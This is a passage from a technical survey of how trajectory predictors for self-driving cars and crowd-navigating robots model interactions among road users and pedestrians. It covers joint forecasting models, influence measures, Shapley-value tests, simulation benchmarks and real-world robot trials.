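Here q(s_i | h) is the probability that the separate forecast gives to a path, E_pair is a learned penalty for two paths that don't fit together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all the penalties are zero, the formula is the product of the separate forecasts.

At the one-lane gap, multiplying the two cars' separate probabilities gives each of the four outcomes 25%. Suppose the model has learned a penalty of 3 for both cars going and for both waiting. It multiplies the probability of each of those outcomes by e⁻³, or about 0.05, then rescales all four to sum to 100%. The two outcomes in which one car yields rise to about 48% each, and the other two fall to about 2% each.

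If each road user has six possible paths, the table for a pair contains only 36 penalties. The model combines the tables by repeatedly adjusting each path's probability to fit the likely paths of the road user's neighbours, and three rounds are enough. On Waymo's interaction test, JFP scored an mAP of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for MultiPath++. On the validation scenes, the average number of overlaps between the two road users' predicted paths fell from 0.064 to 0.030 per scene.

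The more revealing experiment covered up to 40 road users per scene. Luo and colleagues compared a version of their predictor that scored only the links between the recording car and every other road user with one that scored any pair whose most likely paths came close. They counted all overlaps, and separately those involving the recording car. Subtracting the second count from the first gives the overlaps among third parties.

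| Links the model scores | Overlaps involving the recording car, per scene | Overlaps among the others, per scene |
|---|---|---|
| None (MultiPath++) | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Only links to the recording car | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Any pair whose likeliest paths come close | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Modelling only the links between the car and other agents more than halved the clashes that involved the car, but did not reduce clashes among the other agents. Scoring the links among those other agents reduced the clashes among them by 18%.

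However, a model could avoid all overlaps without forecasting well, for example by predicting that everyone will stand still. When Luo and colleagues replaced the learned penalties with a simple ban on paths that touch, there were slightly fewer overlaps, but the average error in the final positions of nearby pairs rose from 0.96 to 1.23 metres.

For their largest experiment, on a Waymo dataset about 1,000 times bigger, Luo and colleagues used only the version with links to the car itself, because they considered the car's joint future with each other road user "most relevant for robust and safe planning". That is a sensible way to save effort in ordinary traffic. But a model of this kind would have had no link between the Nissan and the pedestrian, the pair that mattered in the Cruise crash.

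### Generating everyone's motion in turn

A driver can react to someone who is reacting back, and neither a one-way arrow nor a choice among finished paths represents this well. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, borrowed a method from language models, which produce text one token at a time, each chosen in light of what came before. MotionLM's tokens are small movements. It has 169 of them, and it picks one for each road user every half second. If m_(i,t) is road user i's movement at step t, then

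p(all movements | h) = Π_t Π_i p(m_(i,t) | everyone's movements before t, h).

Road users move independently within a step, but at the next step each choice can depend on what all of them just did. Seff and colleagues justify the half-second step with evidence that drivers usually need at least that long to lift their foot from the accelerator when a car ahead brakes. Predicting 8 seconds for a pair of road users takes 32 tokens. The model generates hundreds of possible futures and groups them into six joint forecasts.

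Preventing the two road users from responding to each other's forecast movements raised overlaps from 2.9% to 4.0%. In one scene, this restricted version predicted that a turning car would hit a cyclist, while the full model predicted that the car would wait. When the road users could take account of each other only at the start, mAP was 0.201, compared with 0.215 when they could do so every half second. Their reactions to each other during the 8 seconds therefore improved the score by about 7%.

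### Who leads, and why separate forecasts keep up

Results for the earlier models on Waymo's interaction test, averaged over 3, 5 and 8 seconds, show how close the contest was:

| Model | How it forms a joint forecast | Scenes missed by all six forecasts | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2I | Influencer first, then reactor | 55% | 0.124 |
| MTR | Multiplies separate forecasts | 44% | 0.204 |
| JFP | Penalises paths that don't fit together | 42% | 0.205 |
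| MotionLM | Moves both road users in half-second steps | 41% | 0.218 |

MTR treats the two road users as independent, yet it almost tied with JFP and easily beat M2I. The networks differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of joint prediction. It does show that, at least on this metric, better forecasts for each road user can make up for not modeling how the two are related. This is less surprising given how well six guesses can cover the possible outcomes for a pair.

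*TrajFlow* (2025) combines separate forecasts into joint ones and still outperformed its baselines in mAP on the interaction data, although it lists complex interactions among its common failures. *JAM* (2025) refines separate forecasts into joint ones and uses the surrounding road users only as background. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), which follows the rules of Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, forecasts six futures for the pair as a whole. All three still address a task that covers only two road users, so a high score from any of them would not show whether it can predict chain reactions.

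### Measuring one driver's influence on another

The method by which Tolstaya and colleagues gave a forecaster B's true future is called conditional behaviour prediction. It can also measure influence, by how far the forecast for C shifts. They trained their network by supplying the true future of a randomly chosen vehicle in 95% of the examples and leaving it out in the other 5%. The influence of a particular path b on C is then

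D(b) = Σ_c p(c | b, h) × log₂( p(c | b, h) / p(c | h) ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if B's path doesn't change the forecast, and 1 bit at the one-lane gap. The interactivity score is the average of D over everything B might do.

The interactivity score is an average, so it can be low even when two agents are strongly linked. Suppose B brakes hard in 1% of cases, and C brakes hard in those cases and no others. Learning that B will brake hard changes the forecast for C by 6.6 bits, but the score is only 0.08 bits because B rarely brakes hard. A planner that used the score to decide which pairs to watch could ignore B and C until it was too late to react.

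To save computing, Tolstaya and colleagues ranked the cars in each scene, typically 10 to 32, by their interactivity with the self-driving car. They stopped forecasting the low-scoring cars but kept them as inputs to the model. Forecasts of the self-driving car's own path improved, as long as the model still forecast at least the three highest-scoring cars. So in ordinary driving, the model doesn't need to forecast most third parties. The experiment provides little evidence about emergencies, where two people who normally wouldn't affect the car suddenly do.

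Ettinger and colleagues applied the same measure to Waymo's data to check that their search rules had worked. D was greater than 10 for 73% of pairs in the interaction scenes, compared with 48% in the standard ones, so the selected pairs are clearly more closely linked. But D, like mutual information, can also be large for two cars that are merely stopping at the same red light.

Giving the model a car's future path also causes a different error, which Seff and colleagues demonstrated with two cars in a line. They gave MotionLM the path of the rear car, which slowed to a stop, and used it to predict what the front car would do. One version received the rear car's whole path in advance and predicted that the front car would stop too. In the recordings, a following car usually stops because the car ahead has stopped, so the model inferred the cause from the effect. The other version received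 the rear car's movements only as they happened and correctly predicted that the front car would drive on.

The first version nevertheless scored better. Giving the model the whole path improved accuracy by 8.2% over a forecast without it, while revealing the path step by step improved accuracy by only 3.7%. This supports Tang and colleagues' warning that recorded data favour the wrong kind of model. Seff and colleagues describe how that kind of model could cause a crash when a self-driving car is stopped behind another vehicle. If the car's planner evaluates moving forward, the model may predict that the vehicle ahead will also move, which could lead the planner to accept a plan that ends in a rear-end collision. They warn that JFP and the model by Tolstaya and colleagues could make the same mistake.

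Step-by-step forecasting prevents later events from influencing earlier ones, but it can't remove hidden common causes, such as a siren that both drivers hear. Seff and colleagues don't claim that MotionLM learns true causes. Tolstaya and colleagues suggest checking whether B's proposed path is likely before trusting the forecast for C. That check would rule out many of the unusual actions for which a planner most needs a forecast.

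### The Sim Agents challenge

Testing a self-driving car in simulation requires traffic that responds to the car. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) set up a contest to simulate such traffic, which comes closer than the interaction task to requiring third-party prediction for a whole scene. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a model receives 1.1 seconds of a recording and must then simulate up to 128 road users for 8 seconds, 32 times per scene. Each road user can respond to the others during the simulation.

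The score, called the realism meta-metric, measures how probable the recorded behaviour is according to the 32 simulations. *UniMM* (2025) lists its components. Four concern speed and acceleration, two concern position on the road, and three concern interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision, which is how soon two road users would collide if they kept moving as they were. Collisions carry extra weight (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

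The first winner, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.517 under an earlier version of the metric. More recent scores are much higher but not directly comparable, partly because Waymo later added a component for running red lights. The current leaders are almost level:

| Model | Training | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | Imitation of recorded traffic | 0.7865 |
| RLFTSim | Imitation, then trial and error | 0.7857 |
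| SMART-R1 | Imitation, then trial and error | 0.7855 |
| VBD | Simulator whose traffic users can steer | 0.7200 |

SMART-R1, from *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), builds on the MotionLM approach. It predicts movement tokens, and its developers then fine-tune it on its own simulations. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism metric itself as the reward, so its score is weaker evidence of realism in general. *AutoWorld* (2026) scored at the same level without any such reward.

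The leading models' advantage comes mostly from components other than interaction. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that VBD trails SMART-R1 by 0.11 on the road-position components, 0.08 on speed and acceleration, and 0.03 on interaction. The paper's own model scored 0.7145 even though it samples the 8 seconds without correcting them as the simulation unfolds. It fell behind mostly on collisions and on leaving the road. A model can therefore reach about nine-tenths of the leading score even when its simulated road users have little chance to react.

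A higher realism score also doesn't guarantee safer driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a token model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 for realism, compared with 0.725 for models that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. But the token model had more collisions and completed fewer trips. On another set of recordings, AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.1%, compared with 23.9% for the next-best method, but even 8.1% is far more than real traffic would produce in a few seconds.

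The interaction components measure how close road users came to each other but don't identify who responded to whom. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes a more targeted measure, the scene collision rate, which counts collisions between simulated road users, excluding the ego agent. This would detect collisions between third parties, but a low rate could also occur because road users stayed far apart. A more direct test is to alter or remove a road user's neighbours, and researchers who did so found that accurate predictors often make poor use of information about those neighbours.

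## Tests of whether trajectory predictors use the surrounding agents

Most trajectory predictors receive the recent movements of everyone near the target, the road user whose path they forecast. They may still make little use of this information, because the target's own past is usually enough to predict its next few seconds. Researchers have tested this by removing neighbours from the input, or adding fake ones, and measuring how the forecast changes.

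A predictor whose forecast for C never depends on what B has been doing can't be predicting how C will react to B. But a predictor whose forecast does depend on B's behavior isn't necessarily predicting a reaction, as in the earlier example of two cars stopping at the same red light.

### Shapley values

Removing neighbours one at a time can understate their influence on a forecast. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, a car brakes for her, and the target is a second car following the first. A predictor could infer from either the pedestrian or the braking car that the target will slow down. Removing only one of them may therefore hardly change the forecast, and both can seem unimportant.

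Shapley values avoid this problem by adding the neighbours in every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. Here the players are the neighbours and the winnings are the reduction in the forecast's error.

Suppose the error is 3.0 metres when the predictor is given no neighbours. It falls to 1.8 metres with the braking car alone, 2.4 with the pedestrian alone and 1.5 with both. Including a parked van always adds 0.3 metres, so the error with all three neighbours is 1.8 metres. The table shows how much each neighbour reduces the error, in metres, when it is added to the input.

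| Order of adding | Braking car | Pedestrian | Parked van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pedestrian, van | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Car, van, pedestrian | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Pedestrian, car, van | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Pedestrian, van, car | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Van, car, pedestrian | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Van, pedestrian, car | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1.05** | **0.45** | **−0.3** |

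The three averages add up to 1.2 metres, which is the whole improvement from 3.0 to 1.8. For n neighbours, let v(S) be the reduction in error when the predictor sees only the neighbours in the set S. The Shapley value of neighbour i is then

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Since 24 neighbours form almost 17 million sets, researchers can average over a random sample of orders instead.

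A Shapley value doesn't show how a neighbour's influence reached the target. The pedestrian in the example affected the target only by making the car between them brake, but her Shapley value could have been the same if the target had braked for her directly.

### Predictors that relied on the target's own past

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, computed Shapley values for several leading predictors on three standard datasets: pedestrians in ETH-UCY, mixed traffic on Stanford's campus, and city driving in Boston and Singapore in nuScenes. They averaged the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene across scenes to get a "social interaction score". They also added a random neighbour, copied from another moment or scene, that could not have influenced the target.

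On all three datasets, the predictions depended almost entirely on the target's own past. The most helpful real neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as the random one. Even this comparison favoured the real neighbours, because the best of several will look somewhat useful by luck alone.

The predictors did use neighbouring agents when Makansi and colleagues trained them on SportVU, a set of tracking data from professional basketball games. The table gives the average error of one predictor, Trajectron++, with and without neighbours. The datasets use different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

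| Data | Error with neighbours | Error without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY pedestrians | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Stanford campus | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| nuScenes driving | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| SportVU basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |

Information about neighbours reduced the prediction error on basketball by 27%. Trajectron++ pools all neighbours of the same type, so Makansi and colleagues built a stronger version that keeps a separate link to each one. With that version, neighbour information reduced the error by 36%, and real players helped far more than random ones. In one counter-attack, three other players and the ball improved the forecast, while the target's own past mattered relatively little. This type of network can evidently learn interactions, so the poor results on streets and pavements may be due more to the recordings than to the network's design.

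### Removing road users who should not matter

A good predictor should also ignore road users who are irrelevant to the target. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people watch each scene in the validation part of Waymo's motion dataset and mark every road user who would influence a human driving the recording car. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and only 13% did. The researchers then deleted the rest and had several predictors forecast the recording car's path again.

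Deleting the irrelevant road users made the forecasts only slightly worse on average. The error of one predictor, MultiPath++, rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But errors in individual scenes changed a lot in both directions, and the forecast improved in 43% of scenes. Ignoring direction, MultiPath++'s error changed by an average of 0.141 metres per scene, or 37.5% of its original average error. For the other predictors, the average change was between 25% and 35%.

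One of the new forecasts had the car making a right turn partway along a straight road, and another had it slowing down although the road had become emptier. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that predictors may use parked cars instead of the map to infer where the road runs.

The predictors did respond to relevance, however. Most scenes contain many more irrelevant road users than relevant ones, so deleting all the irrelevant ones changes the input more. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers, the error changed by 0.145 metres for relevant road users and 0.051 metres for irrelevant ones. The joint version of one predictor, SceneTransformer, was more sensitive to irrelevant deletions than the version that forecasts each road user separately (34.5% against 26.6%). The researchers guess that joint training makes a model attend more to all road users, including irrelevant ones.

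The labels don't reliably capture third-party reactions, where one agent affects the recording car by changing what another agent does. Roelofs and colleagues expected that if the recording car was behind a queue of five cars, labellers would mark only the car directly in front, even though braking by the first car in the queue could eventually make the fifth brake. The benchmark can therefore penalise a predictor for taking account of a real chain of reactions.

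Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, criticised the labels for this reason and replaced them with a simulation in which 8 to 18 pedestrians steer around one another. Deleting one pedestrian and rerunning the scene gives that person's true effect on the target. The effect counts as indirect if the target never had that person in view but changes course because somebody in between reacted. The researchers also used the simulation to show another flaw in the earlier test. Removing several people who were each irrelevant alone often changed the target's path.

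Rahimi and colleagues trained six predictors on the simulated scenes and compared the change each one forecast after a deletion with the true change. The average error was 0.02 to 0.05 when the deleted person was irrelevant, 0.33 to 0.72 when the person was a direct influence, and 0.35 to 0.72 when the person was an indirect one. They take the low error for irrelevant people as a sign that predictors already handle them fairly well, but a predictor that ignored everybody would do even better on that measure, so the errors for people who matter are more informative. All six predictors did worse on indirect influences than on direct ones, though one did so by only 0.001, and the researchers found that predictors severely underestimate indirect effects. This is the most direct evidence in these studies about links between third parties, but it comes from simulated people who follow fixed rules.

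A more recent benchmark built on the same human labels shows that predictors are still sensitive to irrelevant road users. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) held back the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, deleted those road users, and used the edited scenes to test four predictors trained on the remaining scenes. The predictors' average error was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. Error was also 6% higher for a simple baseline that never sees neighbours and so can't have been affected by the deletions, which means these scenes must be somewhat harder in themselves.

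### Helpful neighbours and harmful ones

A neighbour can strongly affect a forecast without improving it. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values to sort the neighbours in each scene into those that improved the forecast ("Super Agents") and those that made it worse ("Confounding Agents"). They measured improvement by negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a predictor gives a lower probability to the path the target took. They then ran each predictor with no neighbours, with all of them, and with only the helpful ones.

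The table shows the average error, in metres, of each predictor's best guess. The last column gives the results of the attempted remedy, an information bottleneck. The two datasets measure error over different periods, so errors can't be compared between them.

| Predictor | Data | No neighbours | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | All, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.042 |
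| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.948 | 0.882 | 0.985 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.683 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| BeTop (joint) | Waymo pairs | 1.221 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.018 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that the helpful and harmful effects of neighbours nearly cancel out. Their figures support this only for nuScenes, and only in part. On nuScenes, helpful neighbours alone would have reduced QEANet's error by 0.155 metres, but harmful ones cancelled 0.092 metres of that gain, or 59%. Measured by negative log-likelihood, harmful neighbours cancelled 67% of the gain for QEANet and 75% for LAformer. On the Waymo data, they cancelled only about 3% of the gain for MTR and EDA, and about a quarter for BeTop.

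The column for helpful neighbours also overstates their benefit, because the researchers chose those neighbours after seeing where the target went. Even if every neighbour changed the forecast at random, some changes would happen to bring it closer to the target's actual path, and keeping only those would reduce the error. *Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) shows how hard it is to choose in advance. Masking one person per scene, chosen with hindsight, gave more accurate forecasts than using everyone, but a filter that had to choose without hindsight improved accuracy only in certain cases.

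Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Each copy was consistent about which neighbours helped its predictions, but the five copies disagreed with one another about as much as they would have by chance. This is the most worrying result, because the copies should have agreed if the predictor had learned who really influences whom. The researchers also compared MTR's attributions with the human labels from the Waymo scenes. Road users labelled relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to help, and those labelled irrelevant were no more likely than chance.

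This measure of agreement records only whether a neighbour helped or harmed the forecast, not by how much. A parked car that shifts the forecast by a centimetre counts as much as the car in front, so some of the disagreement may be about neighbours that hardly matter. Another of their tests supports this explanation. MTR's error changed by 62% when they removed the relevant road users and by 13% when they removed the irrelevant ones, a much larger difference than for MultiPath++ in 2022 (41% and 37%). MTR therefore depends mostly on the right road users, even if it doesn't always use them well.

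### The information bottleneck

Jost and colleagues tried to filter out harmful neighbours by limiting how much the predictor can learn about them. Let x be the target's own past, n the information about its neighbours, y the target's future and t a compressed version of n. A conditional information bottleneck trains the network to minimise

−I(y; t | x) + β × I(n; t | x),

where I is mutual information given what x already reveals. The first term rewards t for carrying information about the target's future that the target's own past doesn't contain. The second charges for every bit about the neighbours that gets through, at a price β. The position of a parked van costs bits and normally earns nothing back, so the network should learn to drop it. The method needs no human labels, but it learns what is useful from the same recordings as before. If vans in those recordings happen to be parked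 on streets where traffic is slow, the van's position will still earn its place.

The bottleneck's benefits were small. On the full set of Waymo validation scenes, it reduced MTR's error by about 1% and EDA's by about 2%. QEANet also improved by 1%, but it improved almost as much when given no neighbours, so the researchers don't attribute the gain to better use of neighbours. LAformer's error rose by 4%, although it assigned better probabilities to its predictions.

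The bottleneck also made BeTop, the only joint predictor in the study, less accurate. Its error rose by 3%, and the share of scenes in which all its guesses missed rose from 29.8% to 31.8%. Results with the bottleneck varied between the three training runs, so chance may explain part of these increases. In the tests on BeTop, the researchers removed only bystanders, never either member of the target pair, so the results don't show whether BeTop's forecast for one member depends on the other.

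Forecasts were steadier with the bottleneck. Random noise in the input disturbed LAformer's forecasts about a third as much as before, and removing irrelevant road users disturbed those of MTR and EDA less. Removing *relevant* road users also had less effect, which Jost and colleagues count as an improvement, but a forecast ought to change when the car in front disappears. Separately trained copies still differed in which neighbours helped their forecasts, and the researchers acknowledge that the bottleneck didn't enable the predictors to distinguish causes from coincidences.

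### Rare interactions and average error

A predictor that makes little use of neighbours may still be able to use them. Makansi and colleagues point out that a score near zero shows a failure only if we already know that the neighbour influenced the target. Neighbours often have no such influence in ordinary traffic. *InterHub* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which up to 53.6% of the vehicles in Waymo's dataset were stationary.

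Neighbours also mattered more where the data contained more interaction. Including them reduced MTR's error by 22% on Waymo's scenes, which Ettinger and colleagues selected for encounters such as merges and turns. It reduced QEANet's error by 6% on nuScenes. The two predictors differ in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole gap. The 22% may also be too high, because MTR learned to forecast with neighbours present, and an empty street is an unfamiliar input that could increase its error. A fairer test would compare MTR with a second copy trained without neighbours.

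A small average benefit can also hide a large one in a few scenes. For example, two predictors might both be wrong by 1 metre in 99 scenes out of 100. In the remaining scene, the target stops for a cyclist. The predictor that takes account of the cyclist is again wrong by 1 metre, and the one that ignores the cyclist is wrong by 7. Their average errors are 1.00 and 1.06 metres, a gap of about 6%, which is as much as QEANet gained from all its neighbours. An engineer looking at the averages might decide neighbours are hardly worth the computing time. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sensibly accepts simple error scores for settings with little interaction, such as motorways.

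Average error can rank predictors differently from measures of safety. In the ordinary scenes that Navarro and colleagues used for comparison, a predictor called Wayformer had an average error of 0.88 metres, compared with 3.65 metres for the baseline that saw neither neighbours nor the map. Yet Wayformer's forecasts ran into the recorded path of another road user in 6.0% of scenes, compared with 4.8% for the baseline. The baseline's lower rate is weak evidence of safer prediction, since a forecast can avoid other road users simply by veering off the road. But Wayformer's fourfold advantage in accuracy did not make its forecasts better at avoiding other road users.

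*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared three planners with an expert driver in 151 difficult scenes. In 65% of scenes, the planner whose paths were closest to the expert's on average added a danger that the expert had avoided. This was the highest rate of the three. The planner with the largest average error did so in 51% of scenes.

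A better test of third-party prediction would score only the scenes in which one road user's action changes what another does. Jiang and colleagues' software can find candidate scenes. It links vehicles whose paths are about to conflict, including chains in which the first and last vehicles never meet, and calculates the least total braking and acceleration that would keep them all apart. The higher that total, the more the drivers have to adjust to one another. But recordings of such a chain can't show how the last driver would have responded if the first had acted differently, and a simulator can show this only for drivers who behave as its programmers assumed.

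## Robots moving through dense pedestrian crowds

Researchers can avoid some limits of recordings and simulators by sending a robot through a real crowd and watching how people respond. The robot has to steer using its forecasts, so a trial also tests whether the forecasts are good enough for that purpose.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described a common failure of robots in crowds, which they called the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. This happens when the planner predicts each pedestrian's movement separately and assumes that nobody will make room for the robot.

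### Why sharper forecasts don't cure freezing

Uncertainty about where pedestrians will go seems to be an obvious reason that robots have trouble in dense crowds. Many planners assume that pedestrians will keep walking at roughly their current velocity, and the error in their predicted positions grows over time. If the velocity forecast could be off by half a metre per second in any direction, then after four seconds a pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle of about 12.6 square metres, and two or three such circles would fill a small dining area.

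Engineers therefore tried to forecast each person more precisely. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that this works only in sparse crowds. Suppose the planner knows exactly which path each of n pedestrians will take. The cost of a path for the robot is then

c(f_R, z₁, …, z_n),

where f_R is the robot's path, z₁ to z_n are the pedestrians' known paths, and c adds up the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. Every extra pedestrian takes up space that the robot could have used. The cost of the robot's best path therefore rises as the crowd grows, even though the planner has no uncertainty left to remove.

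If four people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast down a corridor 4 metres wide, they leave 2 metres of free space. Spaced evenly, they have five gaps of 40 centimetres between and beside them, all too narrow for a robot half a metre wide. But if two neighbours each moved 10 centimetres away from the other, the gap between them would be 60 centimetres and the robot could pass. A planner that treats their paths as fixed will never find this route, however accurate its forecasts are.

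In a tight crowd, two people could make room for a robot only if the people beside them moved too. The robot would then need to predict how the pedestrians will respond to one another as well as to the robot.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's solution, interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), makes one joint prediction for the robot and the people around it. It starts with a separate forecast for each. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case a person's path over time. Its kernel function sets how strongly a person's positions at different times are correlated. Trautman chose a kernel that allows for straight walking and gentle curves, and fitted it to the tracks of real pedestrians. The model updates each forecast as it receives new positions. It can also treat a person's destination as an observation of their final position,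 which narrows the range of likely paths throughout the walk.

The model then links the separate forecasts by multiplying them by an "interaction potential", ψ:

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(f_R | z) × Π_i p(f_i | z),

where ψ = Π_(i<j) Π_t ( 1 − α × exp( −d_ij(t)² / 2h² ) ).

Here f₁ to f_n are the pedestrians' paths, z is everything observed so far, and d_ij(t) is the distance between agents i and j at time t. The safety margin h sets how far apart agents tend to stay, α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α at 0.99, the factor for a pair of agents is 0.01 when they are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart, and 0.87 when they are 2h apart. The factors multiply over time, so a future in which two agents stay h apart for five time steps keeps about 1% of its original weight.

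The potential covers every pair, including pairs of pedestrians, so IGP makes simple third-party predictions. With a robot and five people, 10 of the 15 pairs don't include the robot. Like the pair penalties in JFP, the potential assigns low probability to collisions between two people. It can't represent which person will give way, and it treats two friends walking arm in arm like two strangers.

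The joint distribution is too complicated to calculate exactly, so the planner samples from it. It draws one path for the robot and one for each person from their separate forecasts, combines them into a possible future, and weights that future by ψ. After drawing many futures, it picks the most probable one and moves the robot one step along its path in that future. It then repeats the process with new observations. The robot's plan is therefore the model's prediction of what a cooperative pedestrian would do in its place.

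Trautman first tested IGP on recordings of people outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten scenes, the planner took the place of one pedestrian and had to get from that person's starting point to their destination, while everyone else moved as recorded. IGP's paths were on average 2% shorter than the pedestrians' own. A planner that forecast each person's movement separately took paths 6% longer, usually because it went around the outside of the crowd. IGP correctly anticipated where gaps would open, but the people in the recordings were making room for another pedestrian, not a robot.

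### The cafeteria trials

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people would cooperate with a real robot and whether this would help it get through a crowd. The experiment took place in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, where lunchtime customers crossed in all directions between the food and drink stations. The robot had to travel 6 metres through them at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

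Over about three months, the researchers attempted around 800 runs and collected data from 488. They compared IGP with a "multiple-goal" version, which allows for uncertainty about which food station each person is heading for and when they will get there. A third planner used the same multiple-goal forecasts for each person but did not model cooperation. In the remaining runs, either a person drove the robot by remote control or a simple planner drove it straight ahead, slowing for people.

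Trautman followed the robot in every run and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person and neither seemed to be avoiding the collision. The table counts these emergency stops, and stops for imminent collisions with walls, as unsafe runs. The density bands range from nearly empty floors to about one person per square metre, a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd.

| Crowd density | Separate forecasts | IGP | Multiple-goal IGP |
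|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sparsest) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 (densest) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| **All runs** | **80 of 126 (63%)** | **25 of 89 (28%)** | **21 of 108 (19%)** |

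Trautman and colleagues report that the planner with separate forecasts was unsafe more than three times as often as multiple-goal IGP. But it also faced denser crowds, with nearly half of its runs in the four highest density bands, compared with about a fifth for multiple-goal IGP. If multiple-goal IGP had faced the same mix of crowds and kept its own unsafe rate in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, half the rate for separate forecasts. Basic IGP would have been unsafe in about 42% of runs.

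A twofold difference is still large, and it appears at intermediate crowd densities, as the theory predicts. In the sparsest crowds no planner had an unsafe run, and in the densest nearly every run failed. The planner with separate forecasts didn't account for cooperation, so it often moved slowly along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. The difference might therefore have been smaller farther from walls.

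The simple planner was safe by design but made no progress through dense crowds. It waited until enough people had left, so none of its runs had an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, multiple-goal IGP reached the goal nearly as fast as a human driver.

The main weakness of the trials is that Trautman, who had designed IGP, decided when to stop the robot. The trials also don't show how much the links between pedestrians contributed, because the planner with separate forecasts left out both those links and the links between pedestrians and the robot. A version of IGP with only the robot's links might have done just as well.

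### Crowd-aware reinforcement learning

In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran the comparison that the cafeteria trials lacked, although in simulation. They trained a robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The robot earned 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 0.25 for a collision, and lost a smaller amount for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. A neural network learned to estimate how much reward the robot could still expect from a given situation. At each step, the robot compared 80 combinations of speed and direction and chose the one with the highest total of immediate and expected future reward.

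Chen and colleagues gave the network a "local map" for each person so that it could account for how pedestrians affect one another. Each map is a four-by-four grid of one-metre squares, centred on the person, that records which squares contain neighbours and how those neighbours are moving. The network combines each person's map with their own movement and the robot's, then uses attention, a learned weighting, to set each person's weight. Using one map per person avoids modelling every pair of pedestrians separately.

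The simulated people started on a circle of radius 4 metres and walked to the opposite side, avoiding each other by a fixed rule called ORCA. In one setting they also avoided the robot, and in the other they couldn't see it. Each method ran on 500 test cases in each setting. The table compares the full network with a version that lacked only the local maps.

| Can people see the robot? | Local maps | Reached goal safely | Average time | Average reward |
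|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Without | 100% | 10.55 s | 0.338 |
| No | With | 100% | 10.46 s | 0.342 |
| Yes | Without | 99% | 10.58 s | 0.332 |
| Yes | With | 100% | 10.59 s | 0.334 |

The tests with an invisible robot isolate third-party prediction unusually well, because the simulated people respond only to one another. Even in these tests, the maps saved less than a tenth of a second. The attention mechanism made a much bigger difference. An earlier network without it, which read in the pedestrians one at a time, took 11.82 seconds and reached the goal safely in 95% of cases.

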